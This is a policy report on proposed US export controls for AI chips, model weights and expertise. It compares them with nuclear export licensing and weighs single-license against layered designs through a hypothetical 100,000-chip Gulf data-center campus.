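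The AI OVERWATCH Act is the most important of the three. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compares it to congressional oversight of arms sales. The version in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require Commerce to send Congress each proposed license for a covered chip for China, Russia or several other countries at least 30 days before approving it. The notice would name the buyer and the quantity, and certify that enforceable measures would keep the chips from helping the country's military or intelligence services. Congress doesn't see ordinary NRC licenses in advance, though NRC applicants face stricter legal criteria.

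Under the House text, Congress could stop a sale by enacting a joint resolution within those 30 days. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, has the same wait but does not tie it to a resolution. After *Chadha*, Congress would have to enact a law to stop a sale under either text, which narrows the practical difference between them.

Both texts would also cancel existing chip licenses for these countries. Commerce would then have to refuse every new application within one business day, until two weeks after giving Congress an AI strategy. For the strongest chips, the House text requires refusal with no end date. Its main threshold is 21,000 TPP, between the H200 and the B200, but the threshold is only 4,800 for chips first sold after January 1, 2026. The negotiators seem to have softened the indefinite ban, since Faisal reports one of at least 18 months. The package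 would also address remote access by Chinese companies.

One provision of the House text would loosen controls by letting "trusted" American companies send chips they own and operate to most of the world without a license, as long as they keep most of their computing power in the United States. If the provision survives, a company like Microsoft could expand in Abu Dhabi without applying to Commerce, though G42 would still need a license for its own chips. The US government would then lose some of its leverage over the Emirates.

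The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. This would be the first general way to check where chips are after export and the closest thing in AI to nuclear safeguards, although it would not show how the chips are used. The MATCH Act would require companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML to get American permission to service restricted chipmaking machines in China. It would therefore extend controls on assistance, but only for chip production. As described so far, the package contains no new controls on model weights or AI expertise.

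| Nuclear layer | Nearest AI counterpart | Status in December 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation agreement | Partnerships with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Signed or announced, without a vote in Congress | **No law requires one before a chip export** |
| NRC export license | Commerce license for advanced chips | In force | **No independent agency, and few fixed criteria in law** |
| IAEA safeguards | Companies' own customer checks | In force for some exports; chip tracking pending | **No inspectors** |
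| Consent rights and subsequent arrangements | Remote-access rule | In force since November 19, 2026 | **Host governments have not agreed to it** |
| Technology authorization for reactor designs | Controls on chip technology | In force | **Only partly covers foreign engineers in the United States** |
| Technology authorization for advice and training | Limits on Americans' support for chipmaking | In force | **AI expertise is mostly uncontrolled** |
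| Commerce license for dual-use nuclear goods | Commerce license for chipmaking equipment | In force; tighter rules pending | **Depends on the Netherlands and Japan having similar rules** |
| No clear equivalent | Control on model weights | Removed on November 19, 2026 | **No dedicated control** |

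## Should hardware and know-how be licensed separately for AI?

Most of the gaps in American AI controls concern weights and expertise. One way to fill them would be to copy the nuclear arrangement, with separate licenses and decision-makers for chips, weights and expertise.

### What earlier comparisons cover

Many authors have compared AI with nuclear technology, but mostly with parts of the nuclear system other than export licensing. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 such works and sorted them into four groups: the early history of the technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The division of export licensing among American agencies is not one of them. Authors who study the NRC treat it mainly as a safety regulator, and several conclude that AI needs a single outside body with a clear mandate.

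Supporters of nuclear-style export controls usually start with chips. O'Keefe modeled a 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. Member countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and jointly keep essential inputs from countries that stay out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", a sort of NPT for the best chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the logic of uranium controls to chips, but according to Hatz it also explains where the comparison fails. Chips emit no detectable radiation, and nothing in nuclear trade resembles the release of trained weights.

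The main published case against the nuclear model is AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. AI has no input like plutonium, and smugglers already get around the controls on chips. Also, even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, while a somewhat weaker AI model is only somewhat less useful. This is a good objection to a treaty that promises to stop the spread of AI, but a weaker one to export licensing, which in the nuclear field has often only delayed proliferation.

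These authors don't discuss which agency should sign which license, so the five premises below are a reconstruction of the case for copying the nuclear split. Judgments on those premises are this report's own unless an author is named.

1. Chips, weights and expertise can be told apart in practice.
2. They carry different risks, so they need different tests.
3. Separate deciders catch what one agency would miss.
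4. The government can enforce controls on weights and expertise.
5. The security gained is worth the delay.

### Premise 1: telling the exports apart

*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) points out that computing power, unlike algorithms and know-how, is physical and comes from a narrow supply chain. The think tank RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and also found that physical and non-physical assets are hard to govern in different ways. The nuclear agencies have for decades distinguished a pump from its design.

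Cloud services are harder to classify. A bank in Riyadh that sends questions to a model in Virginia receives neither chips nor weights, yet it gets much of the benefit of both. Tech Policy Press observes that export law developed around transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, and that Commerce's order to Anthropic in June 2026 applied it to a continuously available service. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points to another channel, the model's answers.

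The June order failed because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data. Identifying users' nationality is a different problem from distinguishing weights from chips. Licensing hardware and know-how separately seems right for anything an exporter hands over, but remote access needs its own category. The nuclear rules offer little guidance on remote access because nuclear exporters rarely sell anything comparable.

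### Premise 2: different risks, different tests

An official reviewing a chip export needs to know how many chips are being exported, who will use them and whether the buyer might resell them. Those facts don't show whether a model can break into a computer network. Finding that out requires testing the model.

In July 2026, British and American government testers published the results of such a test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models with their safeguards switched off. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

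An official reviewing an export of expertise would ask how much the training adds to what the recipients can already do. The Energy Department considers this when it reviews exports of reactor technology.

The Commerce Department has already used conditions specific to models. According to the German broadcaster DW, it lifted the June restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Most of these conditions would make no sense in a license for chips.

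Licensing AI chips, model weights and expertise separately is difficult because their risks depend on each other. Weights can't be run without chips, and a buyer with enough chips and expertise can produce its own weights. If a different official reviewed each request, all three could approve requests that are reasonable individually but unreasonable in combination. Nuclear exports also combine, but more slowly. A country with a reactor has to build a reprocessing plant before it can separate plutonium, whereas a company with chips can download an open model and run it the same day.

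The premise holds, but it doesn't by itself justify separate agencies, because one office could apply all three tests and then consider the deal as a whole. The case for separate agencies depends on the next premise.

### Premise 3: what a second decider adds

At Tarapur, the NRC's refusal forced President Carter to defend the fuel shipment in public, but nobody had the power to make Commerce publicly defend its action in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Commerce acted without published criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging the security risks of advanced models, so the government falls back on emergency export controls and private pressure. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls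 the result a de facto licensing system and wants Congress to set clear rules for it.

However, a second decider helps only if it is independent enough to refuse. The Saudi reactor authorizations needed the State Department's concurrence, and the public still learned of them from the press. The 2018 restrictions on China came out of a National Security Council review, and the separate agencies then applied the same policy. Several departments under one president can act as a single decider while adding paperwork. Commerce already refers chip applications to State, Defense and Energy, so another executive office to license weights might add little.

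More decision-makers also mean more opportunities to obstruct a deal. A Just Security analysis of the Gulf agreements suggests that officials who lost the argument over them could still hold up licenses or add conditions. They might be right to do so, but a foreign customer would struggle to tell whether their concerns were about security or politics. Nephew and Bowen (2025), in *Updating the ‘Atoms for Peace’ bargain for the new nuclear age*, describe American nuclear export rules as a "maze" run by several agencies. By contrast, a customer of Russia or China can negotiate the reactor and its financing in one set of talks with state-owned companies.

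The nuclear record supports this premise for an independent agency that applies criteria set by law and publishes its reasons. No existing agency is an obvious candidate for that role in AI. The NRC's staff understand what they are judging because the agency also licenses domestic reactors, but private developers know far more about advanced models than any agency does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which took part in the Kimi K3 assessment, has some of the expertise, but it is part of the Commerce Department and so is not independent.

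### Premise 4: enforcing the controls

A few companies, mostly American, hold the most capable closed models and have strong commercial reasons to guard the weights. That makes licensing easier than it would be with hundreds of suppliers. The government can also punish unlicensed advice, as Allen Ho's conviction shows, though discovering it may take many years.

Model weights and know-how are hard to license because they can be copied. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that open weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, so governments should control hardware instead. Woodward and Rogoyski make the same comparison, and partly blame academic papers and open-source software for the failure of American encryption controls in the 1990s. They expect experts who move abroad to weaken AI controls in a similar way.

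Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its wartime secrecy. Hatz's review describes a study of the project by Toby Ord, who concludes that key ideas in AI would get out even under security as strict as at Los Alamos. Egan gives the newer example of DeepSeek-R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a little over four months after o1's release. Many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, either by training on o1's answers or through informal conversations at Silicon Valley parties.

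Imperfect export controls can still be useful if they delay a country's competitors, and AI Frontiers accepts that they do. But the nuclear record is a poor guide to how long that delay lasts, because stolen weights become useful much sooner than stolen centrifuge designs.

Licensing closed weights therefore looks practical when a company wants to sell them or host them abroad, though it won't do much against theft. Licensing expertise looks practical only for sustained help to a particular customer, because such help leaves contracts and invoices. A broader rule on AI expertise would also burden the foreign engineers whom American laboratories want to hire. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

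### Premise 5: the price of waiting

Nobody can take back knowledge once it has been transferred, so a few months of review can seem a minor delay. The Foreign Service Journal makes a related point about nuclear cooperation agreements, that minimum standards are better than none even though rival suppliers ask for less and so weaken the American negotiating position.

AI loses its value faster than a reactor design does, though. Egan cites research that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. After a review lasting t months, a competitor would need:

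computing power = computing power needed at the start × ½^(t/8)

If a competitor would need 10²⁶ operations to match a model on the day its developer applies for a license, the competitor would need about 7.7 × 10²⁵ after three months. After nine months, the Energy Department's average processing time in fiscal 2020, it would need about 4.6 × 10²⁵, less than half the original amount.

Licensing delays also cost AI customers more than reactor buyers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a 2025 analysis of the diffusion rule, notes that data center developers borrow heavily and count on quick revenue. If approval is late, they have to make loan payments while their racks are empty. CSIS expected these developers to lease their buildings to American cloud companies that already had approval. A utility ordering a reactor plans over decades and can absorb a nine-month delay more easily.

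Even the possibility of a refusal can drive allies away from US technology. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and that alone was enough to make its European allies pay for their own system, Galileo. After the June shutdown, the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

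Shorter deadlines and simultaneous reviews would answer part of this. The premise seems right for the first transfer of closed frontier weights to a new foreign site, since that can't be undone, but wrong for training technicians to work in data centers or for repeat chip shipments to a customer that has kept its promises.

### Rival designs

#### One license for the whole deal

The Trump administration's AI Exports Program already leans towards packages. It invites companies to offer chips, models, applications and cybersecurity together, and the packages it selects get faster licensing, federal financing and diplomatic support. IFP, a Washington think tank that broadly supports it, notes that the program soon fell months behind schedule.

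A single reviewer can see how the parts of a deal fit together, and the customer works with only one office. The reviewer can also use the chips as leverage, for example by withholding them until the customer accepts conditions on the weights. The main drawback is that Commerce would be both promoting and policing the package. Officials may also give little attention to a training course attached to a purchase worth billions of dollars.

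#### Chip controls alone

This is roughly what the United States has now, and it suits anyone who doubts that the government can control weights or expertise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that chip controls assume governments can check how buyers use the chips, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting what they can't buy. The controls don't provide any of these abilities. The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses renting, and the proposed tracking of chips would help with diversion.

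Even with better enforcement, hardware controls wouldn't be enough. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware won't by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI further. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) called chip controls "leaky proxies" because Washington was using them to limit the military use of AI software without restricting the software itself.

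#### Security conditions on the data center

Governments could instead focus on the data center that holds both the chips and the weights. The diffusion rule did some of this. According to CSIS, companies seeking its widest approval had to meet 19 requirements, including ones on staff vetting, record keeping and the disposal of old equipment. IFP wants customer checks, cybersecurity and anti-smuggling measures in every package that gives a foreign country direct access to large amounts of computing power. For countries that aren't close allies, it prefers cloud services run by American companies, because the operator can see basic patterns of use and cut a customer off.

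A private version already exists in the agreement that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 made in 2024 with input from the US and Emirati governments (Chavez, 2025, *U.S. AI Statecraft*). A joint committee is meant to meet every quarter to check compliance, and disputes go to arbitration in London, with financial penalties for violations. Microsoft has also considered a "vault within a vault", which would physically separate the chips and weights from the rest of the site.

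Of the three designs, this one is the most like nuclear safeguards because it continues after delivery. But Microsoft and G42 check their own compliance under an agreement they haven't released, whereas IAEA inspectors work for neither the buyer nor the seller. The arrangement also appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates. Chavez found no equivalent for the much larger Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi as of October 2025. Conditions on a building also can't control the knowledge its engineers take with them when they change jobs.

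### A 100,000-chip campus

Suppose a state-backed company in a Gulf country wants to build a campus with 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about the number Chavez gives for Stargate's first phase. It makes three further requests:

- An American developer would store its best closed model on the campus, so that government data never has to leave the country.
- The company would fine-tune a national model and keep the resulting weights.
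- The developer would train 200 local engineers, most of them in running the data center and a few in training large models.

The Carnegie Endowment rates the GB200, a slightly older chip, at about 2.5 H100s, so the campus would equal at least 250,000 H100s. That is five times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a middle-group country under its basic cap. If 30,000 H100s need about three months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the campus would need about eleven days. Sixteen H100s can hold a model with a trillion weights, so the campus could also run more than 6,000 copies of such a model at once. The importance of the other requests therefore depends largely on the size of the chip order.

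In the single-license design considered here, BIS would review chips, closed weights and expertise together, with its usual referrals to State, Defense and Energy. In the layered design, BIS would license the chips, a technical agency would license closed weights, and a third office would authorize expertise under rules like Part 810, including a general authorization for routine work. Open weights would stay exempt under both designs.

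| Request | Rules in December 2026 | Single license | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | License required | Probably approved with conditions, in about 90 days | The same |
| Closed frontier weights stored locally | Generally no license | Probably approved with the rest, with conditions on storage | Delayed for tests of the model and the site; stopped if either fails |
| National model based on an open model | Generally no license | Visible to reviewers, but hard to stop | Overlooked, because open weights are exempt |
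| National model based on the closed model | Generally no license | Overlooked unless the application describes it clearly | Delayed or stopped |
| Training in running the data center | Generally no license | Approved with the rest | Allowed without an application |
| Training in building large models | Generally no license | Easily overlooked in such a large deal | Delayed, by about nine months at the Energy Department's 2020 pace |

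The national model is the hardest request to handle. An American refusal achieves little if the company starts from an open model. If it starts from the closed model, the fine-tuned copy contains most of what the developer wanted to protect. National Law Review notes that the diffusion rule controlled weights produced abroad. A weights agency could likewise control fine-tuned copies, and let the company use its national model on the campus without receiving the weights.

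Both designs could miss distillation, in which engineers use a closed model's answers to train a copy of it. Local engineers would have permission to query the closed model, many chips, and some training in how to build models, which together would let them do this. In the separate system, each office would have approved its own part correctly, but none would be responsible for the combination. A single reviewer is better placed to notice the risk, but would have to think of it before issuing the license and require the developer to monitor how the engineers used the model.

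Separate layers would protect the weights better, because the review of the weights could take as long as the tests required without delaying the chips. But the chips would then probably arrive first. A company that already had all 100,000 chips could run an open model or start training its own while it waited, and would have less reason to accept strict conditions on the closed model.

Commerce could reduce this problem under either design by licensing the chips in stages, for example 25,000 at first and the rest after site inspections. A company still waiting for 75,000 chips would have good reason to keep its promises about the weights, as a utility does when it needs more fuel.
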